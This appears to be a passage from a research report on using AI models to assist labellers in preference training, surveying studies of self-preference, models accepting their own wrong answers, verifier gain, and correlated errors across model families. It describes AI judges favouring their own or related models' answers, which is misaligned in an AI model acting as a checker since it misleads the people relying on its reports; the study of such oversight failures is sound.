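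For these reasons, Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The true share could be much higher, and it may differ for larger models or models with reasoning training. This share, not the 64.5% gap, limits what a copy can contribute as an assistant.

### Favouring one's own answer is not the same as believing it

Researchers often use the term *self-preference* for a related problem, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because the judge wrote it. The judge may be recognising its own style. A judge that shares the writer's false belief will also approve the wrong answer, but because it believes the claim. Rewriting the answer in another style might reduce self-preference, but the judge would still approve a claim it believes.

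The two are easy to confuse in an experiment. When a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one, it may be favouring itself, or the question may simply be too hard for it to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. For each question on which a judge had given the worse answer, they found another model that had also given a worse answer than the reference. They then measured

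$$\Delta = s(\text{own}, \text{reference}) - s(\text{other}, \text{reference})$$

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer over the second. If the judge is merely confused, it should back both inferior answers about equally often, and Δ should be near zero.

After this correction, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. Most of what earlier experiments had reported as self-preference was therefore poor judgement on hard questions, which a developer can't fix by hiding who wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers to maths problems by 20 percentage points, but several other models showed no bias on the same problems.

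On open-ended tasks, it is harder to separate self-preference from a real difference in standards. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 ranks on average. Either cause would produce this result, since a judge that treats a certain warning as essential will include it in its own answer and then reward it. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers measured it. Either cause does the same damage to a preference label, because the assistant's advice favours what the trained model already tends to write.

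### Accepting one's own wrong answers about medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how often models accept their own wrong answers. Six fairly small open models answered questions about medical images, such as whether a finding is present or where it is. Each model then judged, in a fresh conversation, whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Medical images seem to be especially hard for them, since the rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on a sample of everyday images.

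Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it who had written them. This design allowed for judges that accept almost anything and for models whose errors fool every judge. Across 122,364 judgements, every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high, depending on the model. At these ratios, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept between roughly 78% and 93% of its own.

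The researchers then tested whether this was just general favouritism, which should apply equally to right and wrong answers. They drew 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and had all six models judge each one. On average, a model accepted its own right answers about 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the difference was about 17.6 points. The extra 7.09 points (95% confidence interval 2.21 to 11.97) suggest that general favouritism does not explain the whole effect.

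This second result is weaker than the first. The extra preference for wrong answers ranged from 26 points for Gemma 4 to −7 points for Phi-4, and no single model's result was significant after correction for testing six models.

Even the preference for right answers need not be a bias towards the model's own work. The judges did not know which model had written each answer. A model that answered correctly usually had some grounds for its answer, and a fresh copy with the same grounds would accept that answer more readily than a right answer it would not have given itself. For the same reason, it would also accept its own errors. Jin and colleagues suggest shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes.

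Another experiment points towards shared ignorance. The researchers took a sample of wrong answers and had the same model answer each question again in a fresh conversation. The new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases, and only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Neither deference nor self-preference can explain these repeated errors, because the model could not see the original answer.

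### Corrections that a program has checked

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) used a different kind of test and found no sign that models resist correction of their own work. The researchers gave four mid-range models writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When a draft broke an instruction, they generated small edits and kept one that the program confirmed had fixed the problem. The model that wrote the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation, without knowing who had written the draft.

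Over 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the writers were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept corrections. When a writer rejected an edit, it nearly always cited a supposed flaw in the edit, such as a spoiled rhyme scheme, rather than a preference for its own version.

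Guey and Bougault point out that the outside models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, so a lenient writer could look unbiased next to a strict one. They also can't rule out an effect smaller than about 13 points. A better comparison would use a fresh copy of the writer as well as several outside models.

This result is compatible with the one on medical images. Here, someone else had already found the flaw and written the repair, so the model only had to recognise that the edit met a simple instruction. In the medical test, the model had to find the error itself. A model can accept corrections and still be unable to detect when one is needed. If a labeller misses an error, such an assistant won't point it out, even though it would have agreed with a labeller who spotted it.

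### What a separate copy can add as an assistant

A separate copy of the model does not have the conversation in which the answer was written, and it reads the answer as someone else's. This could make a large difference for a model that rarely corrects itself while writing, but the difference seems small for a strong model explicitly told to review its work. In Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for planted errors in material it had written. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one. The difference was not significant. Only a repeated review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

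Adding more copies did not help much either. In Song's later comparison, on the same 150 planted errors, one fresh session found 56 and a second raised the total to 64. Pairing the first session with GPT-5.4 instead raised the total to 85, though this may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. The doubts about Song's same-model records apply to both sets of results.

A better checking procedure can get more out of the same model. Jin and colleagues developed one called MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that the model has already accepted:

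1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. From the two answers, it then writes a narrow question about the image that would tell them apart.
2. A fresh copy looks at the image and answers only that narrow question, without seeing either answer.
3. Another copy reads this observation and picks the answer it supports, without knowing which one came first. If it doesn't pick the original answer, the procedure withdraws the approval.

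With MirageCheck, the models accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. A copy can therefore catch some of the errors it would otherwise accept if someone breaks the question down for it. But the models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers, was only 61.2%, when guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also let each model revise its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback. With ordinary checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so better checking prevented the decline but produced almost no improvement.

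It is risky for a labeller to treat a copy's approval as evidence that an answer is right. With ordinary checking, the medical models accepted right answers only about 11 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If half of all answers are wrong, approval by such a model raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to about 54%. In the invented batch of 200 errors used earlier, an assistant that endorsed 71% of them would leave about 98 in the labels, compared with 100 without help, and this ignores false alarms. Stronger models on easier tasks should do better, but a copy may give little protection where the trained model is weakest.

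A copy of the trained model can still help catch slips, flaws that a hurried labeller would overlook, and errors the model made because it didn't use knowledge it had. To catch errors that come from a false belief or a missing fact, the copy needs outside evidence or at least a narrower question. The other option is to use an assistant with different training, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes.

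## Thirty-seven models checking each other's solutions

Having many models mark each other's work can show whether an assistant with different training catches more of a model's mistakes than a copy of that model does. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all far weaker than today's best. One model, the solver, answers a question. Another, the verifier, reads the question and answer, reasons about them, and marks the answer correct or incorrect. No human takes part, so the study measures what an assisting model could tell a labeller but not what the labeller would do with that information.

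The questions came from nine benchmarks with known answers. Three contain generated problems: Sudoku, the multiplication of small matrices, and 3SAT, the logic puzzle from OpenAI's summarisation study. GSM8K contains school mathematics, and AIME contains competition mathematics. The other four are CSQA, which tests common sense; GPQA, which tests graduate-level science; and the science and social-science parts of MMLU, a set of exam questions.

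The researchers sorted the pairs of models into three settings. In self-verification, a model marks its own answers. In intra-family verification, it marks answers by models of other sizes from the same family, and in cross-family verification, answers by models from other families. The main comparison used 21 models trained to follow instructions or to reason, from families labelled Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

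Some models with different family labels are closely related. The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Qwen2.5 checkpoints as the starting points of two of them. Some cross-family pairs are therefore related in a way that could lead to shared mistakes. If relatedness does harm, counting these pairs as cross-family makes the harm look smaller than it is.

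### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues score each pair by its *verifier gain*, the precision of the verifier's approvals minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If the solver is right on a fraction *a* of questions, and the verifier accepts a fraction *t* of right answers and *f* of wrong ones, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a$$

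Gain estimates how much a solver's accuracy would improve with rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one.

A verifier's own accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well it checks answers. Suppose a solver gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, as in the earlier invented batch, and three verifiers mark its answers.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verifier accuracy | Precision | Gain |
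|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 points |
| B | 784 | 160 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 3.1 points |
| C | 600 | 20 | 78.0% | 96.8% | 16.8 points |

Verifier A approves every answer and is 80% accurate because 80% of the answers are correct. Verifier C is the least accurate of the three, but it is by far the most useful filter.

The ranking by gain also holds for assisted labels in this example. The earlier labeller, who catches 90% of flagged errors and 35% of endorsed ones and wrongly accepts one false alarm in ten, ends up with 130 wrong labels with help from A, about 110 with B and 51 with C. Working alone, the same labeller gets 100 wrong, so the most accurate verifier makes the labels worse. But C also raises 200 false alarms, and gain doesn't include the time a labeller would spend on them, because a system that resamples just asks the solver again.

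In a test on 144 pairs of smaller models, gain predicted the improvement from real rejection sampling, and predicted it better when the solver had up to ten attempts than when it had three. Gain is less reliable for questions that a solver gets wrong every time, because rejecting those answers raises precision but no later attempt will be right. For labelling, giving credit for these rejections is an advantage over the best-of-N comparisons in the summarisation study, which give none for recognising such errors.

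### Which wrong answers the verifiers accepted

Self-verification gave the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers, but they accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Larger models rejected fewer right answers but did not consistently accept fewer wrong ones.

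The trend with strength has another possible explanation. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong solver, whose remaining errors may be hard for anyone to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers and found that stronger solvers' errors were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Both pairs count as cross-family by Lu and colleagues' definition, so a shared family can't explain the drop. They also found that stronger solvers' answers contained fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and that their mistakes tended to occur within consistent reasoning.

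The overall ranking of the three settings is less open to this objection, because every solver appears in each setting. Unequal pairs could still raise the cross-family average, since a strong verifier can improve a weak solver a lot. But intra-family pairs also differ in strength, with one model sometimes more than a hundred times larger than the other, and they gained less.

Lu and colleagues also measured directly how similar 12 of the smaller models were to each other. They converted each model's solutions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content, and compared them. The more similar a solver's and a verifier's solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across families. Gain fell as similarity rose for pairs from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

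The researchers conclude that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Comparing embeddings can't establish this, because two models that make the same mistake will often write similar solutions, so the measure may reflect shared errors rather than a preference for familiar reasoning. It may also reflect model strength, since two strong models usually reach the same right answers.

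A second measure partly addresses this problem. The researchers calculated how much probability each verifier assigned to each solver's text, then subtracted the solver's average across all verifiers. This mostly compares different verifiers reading the same solver's answers, so the difficulty of a solver's errors can't account for much of the result. When verifiers assigned the text more probability, they again accepted more wrong answers, and cross-family gains again fell. But some verifiers may be more lenient than others. Jin and colleagues controlled for both leniency and difficulty in their experiment on medical images and still found that models were especially likely to accept their own errors. Relatedness therefore probably matters, but the rise in self-acceptance among stronger models is weak evidence of how much.

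### Models that have already checked their answers

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which for both families included reinforcement learning on reasoning. Solver accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. As verifiers, the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers, and their gains from self-verification fell, but their gains from cross-family verification rose, especially for Qwen3.

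The cross-family result is easier to interpret because the solvers stay largely the same while the verifier improves. In self-verification, training also changes the solver. A solver that makes fewer errors leaves less room for verification to help, and its remaining errors may be of a different kind.

The researchers suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. They searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

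On this reading, a model can accept a larger share of its own errors without becoming worse at spotting them. For example, a model might make 30 errors in 100 answers and be able to recognise 20 of them on checking. If it doesn't check while solving, it submits all 30 errors and later accepts 10 of them, or a third. If it does check while solving, it corrects the 20 it recognises, submits the other 10, and later accepts all of those. The acceptance rate triples, although the model misses the same 10 errors in both cases.

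Searching for phrases shows that a model writes as though it were checking, but not that it corrects anything. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such passages correct answers by marking each place in a solution where a model reached a possible final answer. The study covered eight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Over 90% of the reasoning between one such answer and the next only confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. All the reasoning after the first answer added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

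This makes it unlikely that reasoning models already get the benefit of checking by reviewing their finished answers. They may still correct mistakes before reaching a first answer. Kang and colleagues did not count those corrections as reflection, but a search for "wait" would find them. When Kang and colleagues trained other models on solutions with more reflection, accuracy rose by about 4 points, nearly all of it because the first answer was right more often. Better first attempts would also leave harder errors for a later check.

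Both explanations imply that a copy used as a labeller's assistant will add little to a reasoning model's own work, but they suggest different remedies. If the copy is biased towards familiar answers, a better procedure might help. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. If the copy can't see the error, more checking of the same kind won't help. The same study found that this preference persisted particularly on questions the judge itself answered badly.

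### Why puzzles and mathematics gain more than facts

Checking also gave larger gains on AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku than on the knowledge questions and matrix multiplication. This was true in all three settings, although self-verification added little even on those four tasks. AIME was an outlier in some comparisons, possibly because certain models had been trained on similar problems.

To explain the gains on the puzzles, Lu and colleagues point to the asymmetry between solving and checking described earlier. A single repeated digit in a row proves a Sudoku solution wrong. But their puzzles were small, with at most eight variables in 3SAT and twelve empty cells in Sudoku, so the gains probably came more from being able to test each condition separately than from the puzzles being hard to solve. Mathematics often allows similar checks, such as putting a solution back into the equation.

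A model has to be able to carry out the check, though. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models filter their own solutions to 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen2-72B from about 9% to 26% but did not help the smaller Qwen2 models, even though the rules are simple. They suspect that pretraining data contains plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked Sudoku. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, so even when checking is easier than solving in theory, it may not be easier for a language model.

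Factual questions rarely include a condition that an answer can be checked against. To judge whether a named city is a country's capital, a verifier needs roughly the same knowledge as a model answering the question. Song and colleagues found that self-filtering on trivia questions improved every model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The knowledge benchmarks used by Lu and colleagues are also multiple-choice, and judging whether option B is correct is close to answering the question again. Some of the difference between mathematics and factual questions may therefore come from the multiple-choice format.

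Checking a fact takes slightly different knowledge than recalling it, though, since the models Davidson and colleagues trained could verify a fact before they could produce it. The trivia test could not have shown this because, like best-of-N selection, it only involved choosing among answers the model had written itself.

### Labels on facts, code and taste

Judging by these results, a copy of the trained model will help little with labeling facts unless it can consult a source. An assistant from another model family will help where it knows something the trained model doesn't, but it may have similar gaps. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right about daily stock prices more than 90% of the time, but that their errors coincided at over twice the rate expected by chance. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors on fixed claims were only somewhat less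 correlated across families than within them.

An assistant should help more with code, because it can run a test and show the labeller the result, but it first has to think of the right test. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, analysed 14,320 tests written by four language models. The tests usually covered edge cases that could be inferred directly, but concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual values and error handling, even for simple functions. Of the test failures, 15.6% came from tests that expected the wrong result. A program that fails on an unusual input could pass such a set of tests, and a labeller might find the pass more convincing than a written approval.

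A shared background may be less of a handicap for code than for prose. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that checks built mostly from model-generated data missed bugs in human-written code much more often than errors in model-written code. This favours labelling, where a model has written the code. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a fresh session of the model that wrote the material scored higher on code than GPT-5.4 (F1 of 40.7% against 37.2%). It found slightly fewer of the errors but scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. On technical documents, every reviewer from another developer scored higher than every same-model review. The doubts about Song's same-model records apply here too, and Song did not test these differences for significance.

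Labels on taste have no answer key, so nobody can calculate a verifier's precision. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, so checking may still be easier than producing. But judges also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from all four. They tested whether each family's answers won more support from that family's judges than from the other judges, because a Qwen judge's preference for Qwen answers could also reflect the quality of those answers. Every family's answers did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and controlling for human preferences did not shrink the effect.

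Awuni and colleagues also tried to predict this favouritism from text embeddings, using the same embedding model as Lu and colleagues, and found no relationship. The probability the judge assigned to the text did predict the favouritism, and accounting for it reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Similar content may therefore matter when answers can be right or wrong, while familiar wording may matter more when they are a question of taste.

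In RLHF, both answers in a comparison usually come from the model being trained, so a fixed bonus for answers from that model's family would cancel out. A preference for probable text would not cancel out, because an assistant closely related to the trained model would tend to favour whichever answer the trained model was already more likely to write.

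## How often different models make the same mistake

Replacing a copy of the trained model with an assistant from another developer helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Some leaderboards publish every model's answers to the same questions, so researchers can check this for hundreds of models at once. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two of these leaderboards, one from the AI company Hugging Face and Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They excluded questions that either model got right because two accurate models would otherwise look alike just from usually being correct.

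| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten. Agreement exceeded the random rate for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

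### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Some pairs of models agree on wrong answers far more often than others. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, probably because Meta built one on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A developer who used one to check the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

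The researchers used regression to estimate which factors go with higher agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where many models are proprietary and their architectures unknown, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Based on the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 5 points more often than two average models on Hugging Face, and about 13.5 points more often on HELM. Based on the HELM estimates, switching to an equally accurate assistant from another developer would preserve most of the agreement.

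A third data set is closer to preference labelling because it has no answer key. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of these pairs. They treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because an unusual human rating shifts both models' measured errors in the same direction.

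### When one model's answers serve as the answer key

A labeller who simply adopts the assisting model's answers is grading the trained model against them. Kim and colleagues imitated this by scoring every other model against the answers of one model, the judge. With each judge, the scores were too high for weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer, and too low for stronger ones.

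In an invented example, a judge model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and when it and another model are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 900 |
| Right answers that the judge also gives | 550 | 770 |
| Questions both get wrong | 150 | 70 |
| Same wrong answer | 90 | 42 |
| Score according to the judge | 640 | 812 |

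The weaker model loses credit for 50 right answers that the judge gets wrong, but gains credit for 90 errors it shares with the judge. If the weaker model and the judge chose among the wrong options at random, they would share only 50 errors, and the weaker model would score its true 600. The stronger model loses credit for 130 right answers. Labels like these reward both models for errors they share with the judge, and penalise the stronger model where it is right and the judge is wrong.

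### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Agreement on joint errors does not show how common joint errors are, since two models might fail together on only a handful of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed a broader measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would. For *N* questions, the observed agreement is

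$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_o p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x)$$

where *p*₁(*o* | *x*) is the probability that the first model gives to option *o* on question *x*. This is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{k_x - 1}$$

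where *p̄*₁ is the average probability that the first model gives to the correct option, and *k*ₓ is the number of options on question *x*. The formula assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 0 when the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 when they agree completely.

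Suppose the earlier batch of 1,000 questions with φ = 0.5 has four options per question. Each model gets 200 wrong, so both are wrong on 120 and both are right on 720. Suppose also that they give the same wrong answer on 72 of the 120, and that each model puts all its probability on one option. The observed agreement is 0.792 and the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.653, so CAPA is 0.40. If the models gave the same wrong answer on all 120 questions, CAPA would be 0.54. If they did so on only 40, the number expected if each picked a wrong option at random, CAPA would still be 0.31, because they fail on the same questions more often than independent models would.

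The example also shows why φ can overstate the danger when a question has several possible answers. On 48 of the 120 questions, the two models give different wrong answers. An assistant that compares the trained model's answer with its own would object on those questions, even though its own answer is also wrong.

### Judges and the models they resemble

To test whether similarity affects judgements, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions that make sense with or without answer options, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

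All nine judges marked more answers correct when the model that wrote them was more similar to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because a capable judge resembles other capable models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

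Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the judges preferred familiar answers or just shared false beliefs with the models they judged. The researchers also note that they found a correlation, and that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

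### Why more capable models might share more errors

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's similarity to the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend appeared in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, but not under one alternative measure, which compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face results come from the same leaderboard, so their HELM results confirm the trend more independently.

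Copying accounts for some of the most similar pairs. A developer may build two models from one checkpoint, or use *distillation*, in which a new model learns from an older model's outputs. These practices can also link models from different companies, as with DeepSeek's Qwen-based models. Shared pretraining text is another likely cause, since developers train on much of the same text from the internet, but neither team tested this directly.

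Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, than among untuned ones, possibly because developers tune on similar data. Goel and colleagues also compared models of about the same accuracy from different developers. The CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the untuned versions and 0.17 for the tuned ones. A version of Falcon3 with a different architecture, Mamba, was less similar to Llama, but its CAPA with Llama also rose with tuning, from 0.02 to 0.07. A different architecture may therefore not be enough to make an assistant's errors independent.

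Uneven question difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee identified as the cause in software, is harder to rule out. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models got them right and found that models were only slightly more similar on the hardest group. But they averaged over weak and strong models, so this test doesn't show whether similarity still rises with capability among equally difficult questions.

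### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

People who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting, so random choice among them is a low baseline. Models can favor some options even without seeing the question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave GPT-4o only the answer options for nine questions, 1,200 times each and in random order, and its choices were still far from evenly spread.

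When both models choose the same tempting wrong option, they still share an error, and the assistant will still endorse the wrong answer. The objection matters more for open-ended tasks, which don't supply a tempting wrong answer. There, the model being trained might make a mistake that the assistant would not have made.

Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much of the agreement between models' wrong answers comes from the answer options in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly over the wrong options. To correct for the options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often any given pair's wrong answers to the same question would match. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than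 this estimate predicted. The excess averaged 9% to 17% of the maximum possible, depending on how similar the two models' writing was. Some of this excess may come from question difficulty, because the correction assumes that two models fail on different questions unless they have something in common.

A model that tends to answer "A" when unsure can also create misleading patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill explained. When Ali rotated the answer options, the largest pattern followed the letters, and it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali removed the effect of letter preferences on guesses, only a marginal excess remained, and it seemed to come from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

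*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for each model's tendency to pick certain letters when it answers wrongly, and still found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently give some of the same wrong answers. All four models compared missed the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions. But one of the comparisons had only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

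An apparent shared error can also be a mistake in the answer key. Bradley examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that all of them missed. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. On most of the 160 questions, fewer models chose the same answer, and Bradley considers faulty questions the exception.

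Faulty answer keys could still contribute to the tendency of more capable models to share more errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions. A model that scores 60% has 400 recorded errors, so these questions account for at most 5% of them. For a model that scores 90%, they could account for 20 of 100. Two strong models that answer all 20 correctly will appear to share 20 errors. An audit of the questions that strong models miss together would show how much faulty keys contribute.

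### What newer models show

Most of the models in the two 2025 studies are now obsolete, but newer models still share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions reviewed by legal experts. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is calculated across all the models that failed a question rather than across pairs, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% on HELM.

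A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved alone. The models' low average accuracy, about 75%, partly explains the gap. But if 15 models of that accuracy erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a labeller without legal knowledge would not know which model to believe.

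Some of the ten hardest questions were unfair. Two depended on a document the models had not seen, one concerned a ruling too recent for their training data, and one had an inconsistent answer option. These are problems with the test, but labellers meet similar cases in practice. If the training data for the trained model and the assistant both end before a new ruling, neither model has information about it, even if different developers built them.

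Manrique and colleagues also found that the strongest models clustered together regardless of developer, and that Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their measure includes agreement on right answers. Opus was 86.9% accurate and Gemini 90.5%, so they must both be right on at least 77% of the questions, and we can't infer much about shared errors from the clusters.

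*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the error correlation φ among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. On average, φ was only slightly lower across model families than within them: 0.46 versus 0.53 on a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks, and 0.38 versus 0.40 on MMLU-Pro. All four averages are below 0.66, the level at which the assistant in the worked example began to do more harm than good.

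Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference in correlation between same-family and different-family pairs, but the two kinds of pairs accepted the same false claims about equally often. They tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, which have no tempting alternatives, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. A developer choosing an assistant would therefore learn more from testing the pair than from knowing that the two models belong to different families.

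### Answers without options

Multiple-choice questions can hide shared failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess correctly. If 20 models guess blindly among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is only 0.3%. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without options. At least one model answered each question correctly when options were given, but every model failed on the same 10 questions when they were removed, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. In a separate test of 67 models on 330 open-answer mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17.

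Chen counted questions on which every model failed, but the models may have given different wrong answers. An assistant whose wrong answer differs from the trained model's can still warn the labeller. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) scored five models on 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and most of the others, and higher correlations for other pairs. These correlations also reflect only whether each answer was right, not whether the wrong answers matched.

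Forecasts also show the direction of an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Shared mistakes may not explain all of the models' correlation, because chance events push everyone's errors the same way. Two perfect forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss.

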